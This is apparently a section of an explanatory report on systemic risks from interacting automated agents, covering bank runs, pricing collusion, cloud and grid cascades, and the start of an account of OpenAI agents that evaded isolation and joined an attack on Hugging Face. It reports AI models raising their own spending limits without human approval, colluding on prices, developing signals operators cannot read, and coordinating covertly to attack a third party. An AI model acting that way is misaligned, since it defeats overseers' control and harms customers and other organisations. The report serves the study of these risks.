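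Such a run would not require panic. BTC-ECHO's *Bankansturm in Minuten?*, an article on a cryptocurrency news site, describes software that detects a higher interest rate at a rival bank and moves the deposits of millions of customers at the same time. The article compares this scenario with the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, when phone banking and social media greatly sped up withdrawals. The collapse shows that technology can shorten the time a bank has to respond, but people decided to make those withdrawals, so it is only indirect evidence about AI agents.

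A bank run is in one respect more dangerous than a fall in share prices, because each withdrawal gives the remaining depositors more reason to leave, whereas shares that become too cheap give buyers a reason to step in. A false alarm in a widely used model could therefore cause the bank failure it predicted. Deposit insurance weakens the incentive to withdraw for customers whose money it fully covers, though their agents might still move the money for a better rate. A freeze on withdrawals would stop the outflow, but agents that expected one would have reason to withdraw earlier, like traders who sell before an expected trading halt.

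Barr called for strict authentication, the customer's explicit consent to each action, technical limits on what agents can do, and rules that make them respect norms and values. Requiring customers to approve each transfer would slow a run, but it would also remove much of the convenience of having an agent. Technical limits may fail if the agent can change them. BTC-ECHO reports a test by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale in which nine of ten AI models could raise their own spending limits on a digital wallet without human approval.

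### What the Federal Reserve's survey measured

In the Federal Reserve's Financial Stability Report of November 2026, 87% of the market contacts surveyed named AI as a risk to the financial system. The figure was 50% in the spring and, according to PYMNTS's *Fed Survey Finds Increased Worries About AI’s Impact on Financial Stability*, 30% in autumn 2025. The latest survey had only 23 respondents (Mint, *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt*, 2026), so 87% is 20 of them.

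Their stated worries were mostly not about agents that trade alike. *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system* (Schroeder, 2026) lists cyberattacks, complex financing of the AI industry, and the chance that disappointing AI profits cause a broad fall in share prices. The worries about financing and profits would exist even if no AI system placed a trade. A cyberattack might use AI agents, but it is deliberate harm and doesn't require ordinary financial agents to interact badly.

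In the same survey, 43% of respondents named cyberattacks as a risk, and 52% named a fall in the prices of shares and other risky assets. These are separate answers, so subtracting them from 87% would not show how many respondents worry about interacting agents. The report does mention that risk. According to Mint, it warns that if many traders use similar models, their trading could become synchronised and amplify volatility under stress.

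### How much AI agents handle today

Breeden said that trading firms use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. Consumers mainly use agents for recommendations and still complete transactions themselves. In *AI and Central Banking* (2025), Barr described a similar pattern across finance, where firms used AI mostly for office tasks and customer service and were experimenting with it for trading and credit decisions.

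Investors use AI for advice more often than for autonomous trading. Kohli cites a March 2026 survey of 938 US investors in which 62% said they used AI tools for investment decisions and 22% said they used them to help with their portfolios. Investors who take advice from the same model can make more similar choices even if they place every order themselves, though they will trade more slowly than an agent would.

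Some AI agents already handle money. Barr said in Milan that large banks see agents trying to act in customers' accounts when the bank cannot confirm that the customer agreed. He gave no figures, according to Infobae. BTC-ECHO cites a count by the data firm Chainalysis of more than 138 million transactions by AI systems through one payment protocol, most of them tiny payments for computing or access to AI models. That count doesn't measure what share of investment AI agents control, and the 5% in Kohli's baseline is a scenario rather than an estimate.

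Some of the evidence from outside simulations comes from older automation. Kohli recounts that before the crash of October 1987, institutions managed $60 billion to $90 billion of shares under formulas that triggered sales as prices fell. In August 2007, funds with similar computer-driven strategies sold similar holdings at the same time. These episodes show that when many institutions or funds follow a shared rule, their separate decisions can add up to one large sale, even without advanced AI.

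Chen and colleagues, whose work Kohli uses, provide direct evidence that language models agree with one another. They found a correlation of 0.78 between two leading models' readings of market sentiment. This makes correlated trading plausible, but models that read the news similarly could still place different orders. Breeden cites no market disruption caused by AI agents acting alike, and Kohli says that large-scale data on such agents' trading do not yet exist.

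### Whether AI could make markets calmer

AI might also reduce the danger. In the speech *A Policymaker’s View Of Financial Stability*, Cook (2025), another Federal Reserve governor, said that generative AI in trading could both increase and decrease financial stability. Cheap analysis might let small investors follow a wider range of strategies, and an AI agent would not sell out of fear.

Whether this would help depends on how alike people's decisions are. Investors read the same headlines and copy one another, so their ρ is also above zero. If it were 0.4, replacing them with agents whose ρ is 0.3 would lower the minimum possible variance by a quarter. If it were 0.1, the same replacement would triple the minimum. Kohli compares AI agents with an older kind of automated adviser, not with people who manage their own money, so we can't tell from the simulation which value is closer to the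 truth.

In Kohli's simulated market, more personal advice widened the range of the agents' views. This reduced crowding in individual shares but slightly worsened market-wide falls. The agents' trades in different shares had partly absorbed the selling caused by the risk rules, and these trades absorbed less of it when the agents' views varied more.

Language models may also be less rational than the hopeful argument assumes. Chen and colleagues found that the models' forecasts extrapolated recent returns about three times as strongly as human forecasts did. In Kohli's model, though, removing or tripling this tendency made little difference to market-wide falls.

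Even without fear, an agent may be instructed to sell after a 15% loss, and its order affects the price as much as a frightened person's would. But designers can also make agents trade more slowly. When Kohli's agents spread their trades over ten days, the worst market-wide falls shrank by 36%, and clients did slightly better because they paid less to trade.

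## Pricing and trading algorithms that learn to collude

Unlike a crash, programs that set prices can do harm without any obvious sign that something has gone wrong. If competing shops each let a program choose their prices, and the programs learn to avoid price wars, customers pay higher prices every day.

Economists call it tacit collusion when firms keep prices above the competitive level without an agreement. Before calling high prices collusion, many economists look for a pattern of rewards and punishments that gives each firm a reason not to undercut its rivals. Pricing programs can also charge too much by mistake, but this is less likely to last because a competitor could exploit the mistake.

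### Two programs in a simulated market

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let two pricing programs compete in a simulated market. Each program sells one product that costs 1 per unit to make. The products are similar but not identical, so a program that charges more than its rival loses some, but not all, of its customers.

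In each period, both programs simultaneously choose one of 15 prices. The lowest is slightly below the competitive price of about 1.47, at which neither firm could earn more that period by changing only its own price. The highest is slightly above 1.93, the price a monopolist owning both firms would charge.

The programs use Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. Each keeps a table of scores for every price in every situation, where a situation is the pair of prices that the two firms charged in the previous period. With 225 situations and 15 prices, the table has 3,375 scores. After each period, the program updates the score of the price it has just charged:

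new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + δ × best score in the new situation)

α, which is 0.15 in the main experiment, sets how quickly new results replace old ones. δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to future profit. Because future profit counts, a program can learn that a price cut that raises profit now leads to lower profits later.

The programs begin by choosing prices at random and gradually switch to the price with the highest score. In the main experiment, the chance of a random choice is still 67% after 100,000 periods but less than 2% after a million. The programs start with no knowledge of the market and cannot communicate, and nobody instructs them to collude.

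### The profit index

Calvano and colleagues measure the outcome with an index that is 0 when firms earn the competitive profit and 1 when they earn as much as a monopolist would:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) uses the same kind of market with four firms, each of which earns 0.0815 per period under competition and 0.2011 under full collusion. If the firms earn 0.15 on average, the index is (0.15 − 0.0815) / (0.2011 − 0.0815), or about 0.57, which means they have captured 57% of the possible gain from collusion.

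The index can be low even when prices are high. If all four firms charge 3.00, far above the monopoly price of 2.05, so many customers stop buying that each firm earns only about 0.034. The index is then about −0.40, although customers are worse off than under a monopoly.

Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning settings and ran 1,000 sessions for each. The average index ranged from 0.70 to 0.90 and was 0.85 in the main experiment. It fell to 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four.

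### What happens when one program cuts its price

High prices are hard to maintain because each firm can gain by undercutting the others. In Lee's market, a firm that lowers its price from 2.05 to 1.50 while its three rivals keep their prices unchanged raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34. But if the rivals respond with competitive prices, it earns only 0.08 per period, and after two such periods it has lost more than it gained.

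To test whether their programs had learned to respond in this way, Calvano and colleagues waited until prices had settled and then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program lowered its own price in the next period. When both had been charging 1.78, for example, it cut its price by about 13%, to 1.54. Both programs then raised their prices step by step, usually returning to the old level after five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the program forced to cut its price ended up worse off overall.

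After a small forced price cut, both programs set even lower prices in the next period before prices recovered. This further drop makes sense as a punishment for the cut, but would not happen if prices were merely drifting back to their usual level.

The researchers also removed the conditions that make punishment effective. When they reduced the weight on future profit to 0.35, the index fell to 0.16. Programs with no memory of past prices, which could not respond to a price cut, also earned little more than the competitive profit. These tests are the best evidence that the programs had learned to collude rather than just failed to find the competitive price.

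### Slow learning and artificial markets

With learning settings in the middle of the range, the programs needed an average of 850,000 periods to settle. That is about eight years if firms change prices every five minutes, and more than 2,300 years if they do so once a day. Profits started to rise much earlier, and a firm could train its program in a simulation before using it. But when Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20. It recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time, though that is still a long time for a shop.

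Other economists doubt that the result would hold with a different learning method. Lee's literature review cites work by den Boer and colleagues, and by Abada and Lambin, in which prices look collusive because the programs have explored too little. Asker and colleagues found that prices depend on whether a program also learns from the profits that other prices would have earned. A real firm can often estimate those profits, so its program may compete harder.

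The simulated market is also unusually stable. When another firm entered and left at random, the index fell below 0.60, punishments became mild, and undercutting was profitable in a sizeable share of cases. Calvano and colleagues call their conclusions tentative and note that they did not test lasting changes in one firm's costs. Such changes would make it harder for a rival to interpret a price cut.

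### Language models that set prices

A language model doesn't need years of practice in a market, because its developer has already trained it on a huge amount of text. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two such models in charge of competing firms and told each to maximise long-run profit. The instructions did not mention collusion or retaliation, or that the competitor was a program. Prices rose well above the competitive level within a few dozen periods. In an August 2026 update, they report the same result with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 set to reason at length.

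Small changes in the wording of the instructions had a large effect on profits. One set of instructions repeated that the firm should focus on long-term profit, while another mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. Both led to high prices, but the first brought profits close to the monopoly level. A manager could easily write the first version without thinking about collusion.

The models' written reasoning often included concerns about price wars. To test whether these concerns affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset the simulation to an earlier point and replaced a model's reasoning with a passage from another session about avoiding a price war. The model then set substantially higher prices.

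Most of these experiments gave every firm the same model, but real competitors may buy from different suppliers. Lee tested this in October 2026 using the cheapest current models from four companies, with reasoning set to the minimum. He ran each kind of market 20 times, for 200 periods each. The competitive price was 1.33.

| Models running the four firms | Average profit index | Average price |
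|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini and two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 |

Which model the firms used mattered more than whether they used a mix. The index averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in markets where all firms used the same model, but this difference could be due to chance. Markets with one of each model came closest to competition, though the evidence that mixing caused this is weaker after correcting for the number of comparisons. Prices were highest in the GPT markets, because the agents kept their prices close to one another's and those prices drifted upwards together.

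Lee's agents rarely punished undercutting. After the first 30 periods, Gemini agents cut their prices in response to a new undercut 22% of the time, and Claude agents 18%. In the mixed markets, DeepSeek agents took advantage of this by charging slightly less, and they earned the most. Lee's high prices are therefore weaker evidence of collusion in the strict sense than the high prices Calvano and colleagues found, and a better program might bring them down by undercutting. Fish and colleagues did find a pattern of responses consistent with punishment in their two-firm markets.

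Telling the agents not to collude may not help. *Institutional AI* (2026) studied pairs of newer models in a market where firms choose how much to sell. According to Lee's summary, prohibiting collusion in the instructions did not reduce it, but an outside enforcement mechanism did.

### German petrol stations

The best field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) didn't know which stations had bought the software, so in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* they looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Most of these changes occurred around the time the software spread.

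Gas stations that adopt pricing software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits. To deal with this, Assad and her co-authors used adoption decisions made at a brand's headquarters, which are less likely to reflect conditions at one station. In a 2020 working paper, they estimated that adoption raised margins by 9%, but only at stations with local competitors. Where there were exactly two stations, margins did not change when one adopted the software and rose by 28% when both did.

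This pattern fits a loss of competition much better than it fits improved demand forecasts or lower costs, because those would also have helped stations without competitors. However, a 28% rise in the margin raises the price of petrol by much less than 28%. If a station had been earning 8 cents a litre, its customers would pay a little over 2 cents more.

The study infers adoption from price data and does not observe the programs' rules, so it can't show that the programs learned to punish price cuts. In an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Clark and Ershov (2023), who coauthored the study, discuss another possibility, which is that firms buying the same software may collude through their supplier in a hub-and-spoke arrangement.

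### RealPage and the shared supplier

The best-known legal case concerns RealPage, a Texas company that sells software that many landlords use to set rents. In late 2022 and early 2023, tenants sued RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and managers. The tenants alleged that landlords who should have been competing gave the software confidential data on rents and vacancies, which it used to keep rents high for all of them.

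A federal judge in Tennessee approved settlements worth $359.9 million in the RealPage rent-pricing case on 15 October 2026. Only the landlords and managers have settled, although Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, describes the case as settled. Realtid's *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell*, which cites Bloomberg, reports that 41 companies will pay and that the case against RealPage and the remaining defendants continues. The companies deny wrongdoing, and the court has not ruled on whether anyone broke the law.

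RealPage has settled separately with the US Justice Department. Under a judgment that a court in North Carolina approved in May 2026, it may no longer use confidential data from competing landlords to help set rents, but it did not have to admit wrongdoing. North Carolina's own case was still active then, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*.

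The case is poor evidence that separate programs learn to collude, because the alleged coordination ran through one company and a pool of private data. This also made a remedy easier to design, since a court can forbid a supplier from using that data. If rival programs had each learned from public prices not to undercut each other, there would be no data sharing to stop and perhaps no agreement of the kind competition law usually requires.

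Prosecutors are trying to stop firms from using the excuse that they did not understand their own software. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a senior official at the Justice Department, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

### Collusion among trading programs

The objection about slow learning is weaker in financial markets, where programs can interact millions of times in days or even hours. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates speculators that have private information about what an asset is worth and learn how heavily to trade on it. Heavy trading moves the price and reveals the information, so the speculators earn more as a group if they all hold back. The simulated speculators learned to hold back without any agreement, communication or intent.

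The trading programs reached this result in two ways. In the first, each program trades cautiously as long as the price stays within a normal range. A price outside that range suggests that one of them has traded too heavily, and the others respond by trading heavily too, which removes the profit. This punishes heavy trading, as in the pricing experiment, but the programs watch the market price rather than one another's trades.

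The second way relies on a learning error rather than punishment. When other investors' random trades move prices a lot, a heavy trade sometimes loses money through bad luck. The program then gives that choice a low score and stops trying it, so it never learns that heavy trading is profitable on average. If all the speculators make this error, they all trade cautiously and share higher profits. Goldstein (2026), in slides for a European Central Bank forum, calls the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". In both cases, other investors find it harder to trade without moving the price, and prices reveal less about what assets are worth.

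The second mechanism resembles the insufficient exploration that critics see in the pricing experiments. It is less stable than punishment, because a firm with a better learning method could trade more heavily and take the profits. Until one does, the mechanism still harms other investors.

*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, a later paper from Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, gives the trading programs the ability to plan ahead. It adds trend followers, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, and traders who would bet against a mispriced asset but have too little money to correct the price. The programs buy together, the rising price attracts the trend followers, and the programs then sell to them at the higher price. The scheme can also work in reverse, starting with a fall.

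The trend followers create a feedback loop like the one in the Flash Crash, but here the speculators profit from starting it. This differs from herding, in which agents trade alike without gaining from the coordination. Goldstein reports that the speculators' joint selling can cause a crash-like reversal and that prices become more volatile. So far this has been shown only in a model, and Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes it as something AI speculators could do.

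### How serious the harm is

Overpricing can affect far more people than a brief crash, though each person may lose little. The RealPage settlements cover millions of tenants. Even if there are only two million, the settlement fund comes to less than $180 each before costs, though this doesn't measure how much anyone overpaid. Darius and colleagues also consider tacit collusion among AI agents that trade electricity, which almost every household would pay for.

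A circuit breaker would not stop algorithmic collusion, because prices can rise gradually and then stay high. A high price also looks much the same whether it comes from collusion, higher costs or strong demand. Researchers studying German petrol stations could separate these causes only by using detailed price records and a comparison with stations that had no local competitors.

Investigators can copy and test a pricing program, which they cannot do with a human manager. Calvano and colleagues suggest that competition authorities and courts could demand a firm's program and run it in a simulation of its market. They could then force a price cut and see how the program responds. This test would be less conclusive for a language model if its behaviour depends on the exact wording of its instructions.

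Much of the harm is also reversible. A firm can replace its program, a court can restrict the data it uses, and customers can recover some of their money, though a tenant who had to move out may not get the home back. None of the pricing programs in these experiments could resist such changes. Detecting the collusion is harder than reversing it, and overcharging can continue until someone proves it. The RealPage settlements, for example, cover rent paid over seven years.

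## Automated failures in cloud computing and power grids

People notice when a website or the electricity fails, whereas customers can pay inflated prices for years without noticing. Engineers also investigate these failures closely enough to show which parts interfered with one another. Most of the automation involved is much simpler than a program that learns to set prices, so the failures are a good test of Perrow's claim that the danger comes from how parts are linked.

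### The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other companies. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025, programs could no longer connect to DynamoDB, an AWS database service, in the company's Northern Virginia region. Many other AWS services depend on DynamoDB, and most did not recover fully until the following afternoon. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains what went wrong.

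A program finds an online service by looking up its name in the Domain Name System (DNS), which returns the addresses of machines that can answer. AWS keeps hundreds of thousands of DNS records for DynamoDB and updates them automatically. One component, the Planner, regularly produces a new plan listing which machines should receive traffic. Another, the Enactor, applies it. AWS runs three independent copies of the Enactor in different locations so that the service can keep working if one fails.

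That night, two Enactors interfered with each other:

1. One Enactor confirmed that its plan was newer than the plan in force and began to apply it, but ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The second Enactor then began a routine clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
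4. At the same time, the first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional record and replaced the new plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start, and by now the result was out of date.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use. This removed every address for DynamoDB in the region and left the records in a state that none of the Enactors could repair.

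Programmers call this a race condition, an error that appears only when processes run in a particular order. A single check is enough if plans take effect quickly, and deleting old plans is harmless if none of them is in use. The error could occur only with at least two Enactors, and AWS had more than one only because it wanted a backup. Perrow warned that safeguards can cause accidents in this way.

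Engineers traced the problem to DNS within 50 minutes and restored the records by 2:25 a.m., but other services had already fallen behind. EC2, which rents out virtual servers, must regularly renew a "lease" on each physical machine, and it needs DynamoDB to do so. Many leases had expired during the outage. When EC2 tried to renew them all, the attempts took so long that they timed out, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this feedback loop. At 4:14 a.m. its engineers began limiting new requests and restarting the machines that managed the leases, which cleared the queues. EC2 had restored all the leases by 5:28 a.m.

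New virtual servers could then start, but their network settings arrived late because of another backlog. Some of these servers failed to respond to an automatic health check, which took them out of service and put them back when they passed the next check. This switching overloaded the checking system, which began to remove healthy capacity as well. Engineers stopped this at 9:36 a.m. by turning off automatic removal. Virtual servers already running before the outage stayed healthy throughout, but some customers of companies using Amazon's call-centre service heard busy tones or silence.

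At each stage, people ended the failure by correcting, slowing or switching off automation. AWS then disabled the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition. It also decided to restrain one safeguard by limiting how much capacity a single load balancer, which divides traffic among servers, can remove after failed health checks.

### CrowdStrike's faulty update

On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the computer security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) gives the release time as 04:09 UTC. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices. This was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them belonged to organisations that run critical services.

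According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the July update made the company's software look for a 21st value in a list of 20, and Windows crashed when the software tried to read past the end of the list. The mismatch had been there since February. Tests missed it because the test material accepted anything in the 21st place, so the software never had to read it. The July update was the first to require a particular value there.

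Several of CrowdStrike's checks had to miss the mistake, but no computer's crash caused another's. This was a correlated failure, in which the same update crashed each machine separately, and it has a simpler remedy than the fault at AWS. CrowdStrike now sends such updates to a small group of machines first and to larger groups only if nothing goes wrong. If it had started with 1% of the 8.5 million machines, about 85,000 would have crashed before it could withdraw the update. A gradual release would have helped AWS less, because its defect could stay hidden until the timing was wrong.

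### How an overload spreads

Suppose ten power lines, each with a capacity of 100, share a load equally, and one fails. If each line was carrying 70, the other nine now carry about 78 each and hold. If each was carrying 92, the other nine now have to carry about 102 each, so they all fail.

With n lines of capacity C, the others survive the loss of one only if the original load L on each line satisfies

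L ≤ C(n − 1)/n

Ten lines can withstand the loss of one only if their total load is no more than 90. Raising the load from 89 to 91 makes no visible difference on an ordinary day, but if one line then fails, the other nine fail too.

One weak line can start a cascade at a lower load. Suppose each of ten lines carries 85, and one has a capacity of 90. If another line fails, the load on each of the remaining nine rises to about 94, so the weak line fails too. The last eight would then need to carry about 106 each.

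Grid operators guard against this with the N−1 rule, which requires the grid to keep working after the loss of any single major component. A larger network can meet this rule with less spare capacity on each line. With 100 lines, the most each line can carry rises from 90 to 99. But the rule assumes lines fail one at a time. If a shared defect disables ten of the 100 at once, the rest survive only if each was carrying 90 or less.

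Real power lines do not share a load equally, because the flow through each line depends on the lines' electrical properties and on where power enters and leaves the grid. The example shows why a small change can have a large effect, but it can't predict where a real grid will fail.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

On the morning of 28 April 2025, the Spanish grid met the N−1 rule, which requires a grid to keep running if any single component fails, by all the operators' calculations, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. At 12:33 p.m., all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years in *28 April 2025 Blackout*, and set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate.

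The failure spread through excessive voltage, which had never before caused a blackout in Europe. Generators disconnect automatically when the voltage is too high, to avoid damage. Many also help hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of the electrical flow that moves back and forth without doing useful work. When one of these generators disconnects, the voltage rises and may push others past their limits.

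ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) gives the sequence. At 12:32:57 the grid lost 355 megawatts (MW) of generation in Granada. Nineteen seconds later it lost 727 MW in Badajoz, and one second after that another 928 MW across five provinces. By 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. Digital Substation puts the full blackout at 12:33:29, 32 seconds after the loss in Granada.

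The panel found no single root cause. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, regardless of voltage, and some conventional power stations gave less support than the rules required. Spain also allowed its main grid to run at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, leaving little margin before generators disconnected. Digital Substation reports that at least ten disconnections did not comply with requirements.

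Some of the operators' earlier actions also left the grid with less protection. They had damped swings in the grid that morning, but the measures reduced the flow on some lines, which raised the voltage. They had also disconnected some reactors, devices that lower the voltage, when the voltage was too low. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactor capacity was connected, and staff had no time to connect the rest because they had to switch the reactors by hand.

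An automatic emergency system then cut off customers. This helps when a grid has too little generation, but it could not stop a cascade caused by high voltage, and removing demand tends to raise the voltage further. People had hours to experiment during the AWS outage but only seconds in Spain, where the safeguard that could act in time was suited to a different kind of failure.

The generators disconnected to avoid damage, but this made the wider failure worse, as trading firms did when they paused their systems during the Flash Crash. Power returned throughout Portugal within 12 hours and Spain within 16. The panel considers the remedies, including better voltage control and corrected protection settings, already technically feasible. Faster automation might also have helped, since a machine can switch a reactor more quickly than a person.

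### Data centres that left the grid together

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, data centres in Virginia suddenly stopped drawing about 1,500 MW from the grid. The *Incident Review* by NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, traces the drop to two protective systems that both worked as intended.

A device on a transmission line had failed. Equipment at the ends of the line automatically kept trying to reconnect it, which is useful because many faults clear by themselves, but this one did not. The original fault and the failed attempts to reconnect caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds, each lasting less than a tenth of a second.

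Many data centres counted such dips and typically switched to backup power after three within a minute, staying on it until staff reconnected them to the grid. The first three dips came within 16 seconds, and at the third, about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid for hours. The line equipment had interacted with the counting rule, and many centres disconnected at once because their rules were similar.

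The grid suffered no serious harm. Its frequency rose only from 60 to 60.047 hertz, and operators brought the voltage back to normal. But similar events followed as the number of data centres grew. PJM, which operates the regional grid, says about 1,500 MW of demand disconnected in February 2025. Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says* cites a higher figure of 1,800 MW from NERC's chief engineer.

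The largest event so far came on 22 July 2026, when a mechanical failure on another line led data centres to drop 2,970 MW of demand. This loss raised the voltage, which made more centres drop another 1,099 MW. Part of this event was therefore a cascade, whereas in 2024 most of the centres had reacted to the same voltage dips. PJM's total load fell by about 3,800 MW, nearly 4%. Its operators reduced generation and restored the balance within nine minutes.

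Setting data centres to tolerate brief disturbances would solve the problem. PJM and its members adopted voluntary guidelines of this kind for wind and solar plants in 2019. Six days before the July 2026 event, US regulators ordered NERC to write enforceable standards for large computing loads by the end of the year. PJM does not expect the requirements on tolerating voltage changes until 2027.

### Networks that depend on each other

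Data centres need electricity, and grid operators need computers and communications to control the grid, so a failure can pass from one network to the other and back. Darius and colleagues cite the Italian blackout of 2003, in which power failures disrupted communications that the grid relied on, worsening the cascade of failures.

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev et al., 2010) models how failures spread between two networks. Each node in one network, such as a power station, and its partner in the other, such as a control computer, depend on each other. A node works only if its partner works and it is connected to the main cluster of working nodes in its own network. Destroying some power stations disables their computers, which cuts off other computers, which disables more power stations. Failures keep spreading between the networks until they stop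 or almost no nodes work.

Suppose that each node has k links on average, placed at random. Let p be the fraction of nodes that survive the initial damage and P the fraction still working at the end. The chance that a node has at least one link to the working cluster is 1 − e^(−kP). For a single large network, this gives

P = p(1 − e^(−kP))

In the paired networks, a node and its partner both need such a link, so the last factor appears twice:

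P = p(1 − e^(−kP))²

When nodes have four links on average, a single network shrinks gradually and falls apart only after about 75% of its nodes have been destroyed. A pair of networks that depend on each other collapses after about 39%. Just before that point, about 31% of the nodes still work, and slightly more damage leaves almost none. Buldyrev and co-authors also found that a few highly connected nodes make a single network more resistant to random damage but make paired networks more vulnerable to it.

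Real networks rarely depend on each other so completely. The Virginia data centres kept running on batteries and generators when they left the grid. Backups like these weaken the dependence, and if it is weak enough, networks in this kind of model collapse gradually instead of suddenly. The model also counts connections but leaves out voltage, operators and time, and the Spanish generators shut down while their connections were intact. It places links at random, whereas real power lines mostly join nearby places. The model shows how a pair of networks could collapse with little warning, but it doesn't give the probability that a particular grid will.

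### Conventional automation and learned AI

The published accounts do not attribute any of these failures to AI that learns from data. AWS describes fixed rules for making, checking and deleting plans. CrowdStrike's product includes AI models, but the company says the faulty update belonged to a separate system of pattern-matching rules. The Spanish cascade involved protection settings, fixed control modes and manual switches, and the Virginia data centres followed rules such as counting voltage disturbances up to three. Some data centres run AI, but in that event they consumed electricity and did not control the grid.

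The failures are good evidence that linked automation can fail on a large scale, but they do not show whether AI would make this more or less likely. A learned controller might respond better to conditions its designers did not foresee. It might also be harder to repair, because engineers can read and rewrite a faulty rule but often cannot tell why a learned model acted as it did.

Darius and colleagues report that human operators in control centres still run the main electricity grids, supported by monitoring and control software. They cite research on learned models that forecast demand and renewable generation, and on automated agents that trade electricity. CrowdStrike uses learned models more directly, to detect and stop attacks on its customers' computers. A mistake in one of these models could affect many organisations at once, as the faulty update did.

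### A scenario of a grid run by AI agents

In December 2025, Darius and colleagues at the Fraunhofer FOKUS research institute in Berlin published a scenario about a hypothetical power grid. They constructed the scenario by reasoning from earlier research. In it, AI agents manage appliances and batteries in homes, combine many homes into "virtual power plants" that sell electricity, and help to run national grids and the connections between countries. The researchers describe four ways these agents could cause trouble together.

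The first is herding. Trading agents read a favourable weather forecast as a signal to buy electricity, which raises the price. Other agents and people then buy because the price is rising, and news of the increase attracts more buyers until the price collapses. The mechanism is plausible, but the example is weak because a forecast of plentiful wind or sunshine would normally lower the price. The study's evidence of herding in energy markets comes from oil prices during crises and is not about AI agents.

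The second is tacit collusion among agents that sell electricity. Darius and colleagues cite a simulation of companies that charge electric cars, in which an index of collusion ranged from 0.14 to 0.45, a level they regard as moderate. They also suggest that colluding agents could exploit a price rise that herding had started.

The third is chaotic pricing. Some agents follow trends, others bet against them, and others send false signals to profit from the trend followers. Agents that bet against trends would normally steady the market, but Darius and colleagues argue that this mix could produce repeated bubbles and crashes of unpredictable size.

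The fourth is unplanned communication, which leads most directly to a blackout. Agents that learn to work together can develop their own signals, which people may be unable to interpret. In one cited study, grid agents trained to communicate only when necessary sent 30% to 40% fewer messages and kept the voltage at least as stable. In the scenario, the grid comes to depend on such signals, which may fail in unfamiliar conditions. An attacker could also learn the signals and send false ones, and operators would struggle to find the cause as the failure spread.

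Researchers have observed parts of this chain in experiments, but not the whole chain in a working grid. Darius and colleagues cite a real attack that cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian households in 2015, but that attack did not need AI agents with a private language. Darius and colleagues suggest that security audits or regulators could interrupt such a cascade.

Herding could also threaten a grid even if there is no price bubble and the agents have no private language. Suppose a million households let agents charge their cars at 7 kilowatts whenever the price falls below a set level. If all the cars start at once, demand jumps by 7,000 MW, nearly twice the size of the drop in Virginia in July 2026. Staggering the start times slightly would prevent most of the jump, just as spreading out trades reduced the falls in Kohli's simulated market.

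## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026

In the power grid scenario, AI agents come to rely on signals that nobody planned. Something similar happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents that the company had tried to keep apart found a way to leave one another messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts other developers' AI models and datasets.

Two reports on the incident came out on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's own investigation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) presents the findings of three researchers from outside the company. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at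 OpenAI's offices and took no payment beyond free use of its models, but OpenAI could remove non-public details from their report.

### From a test to an attack

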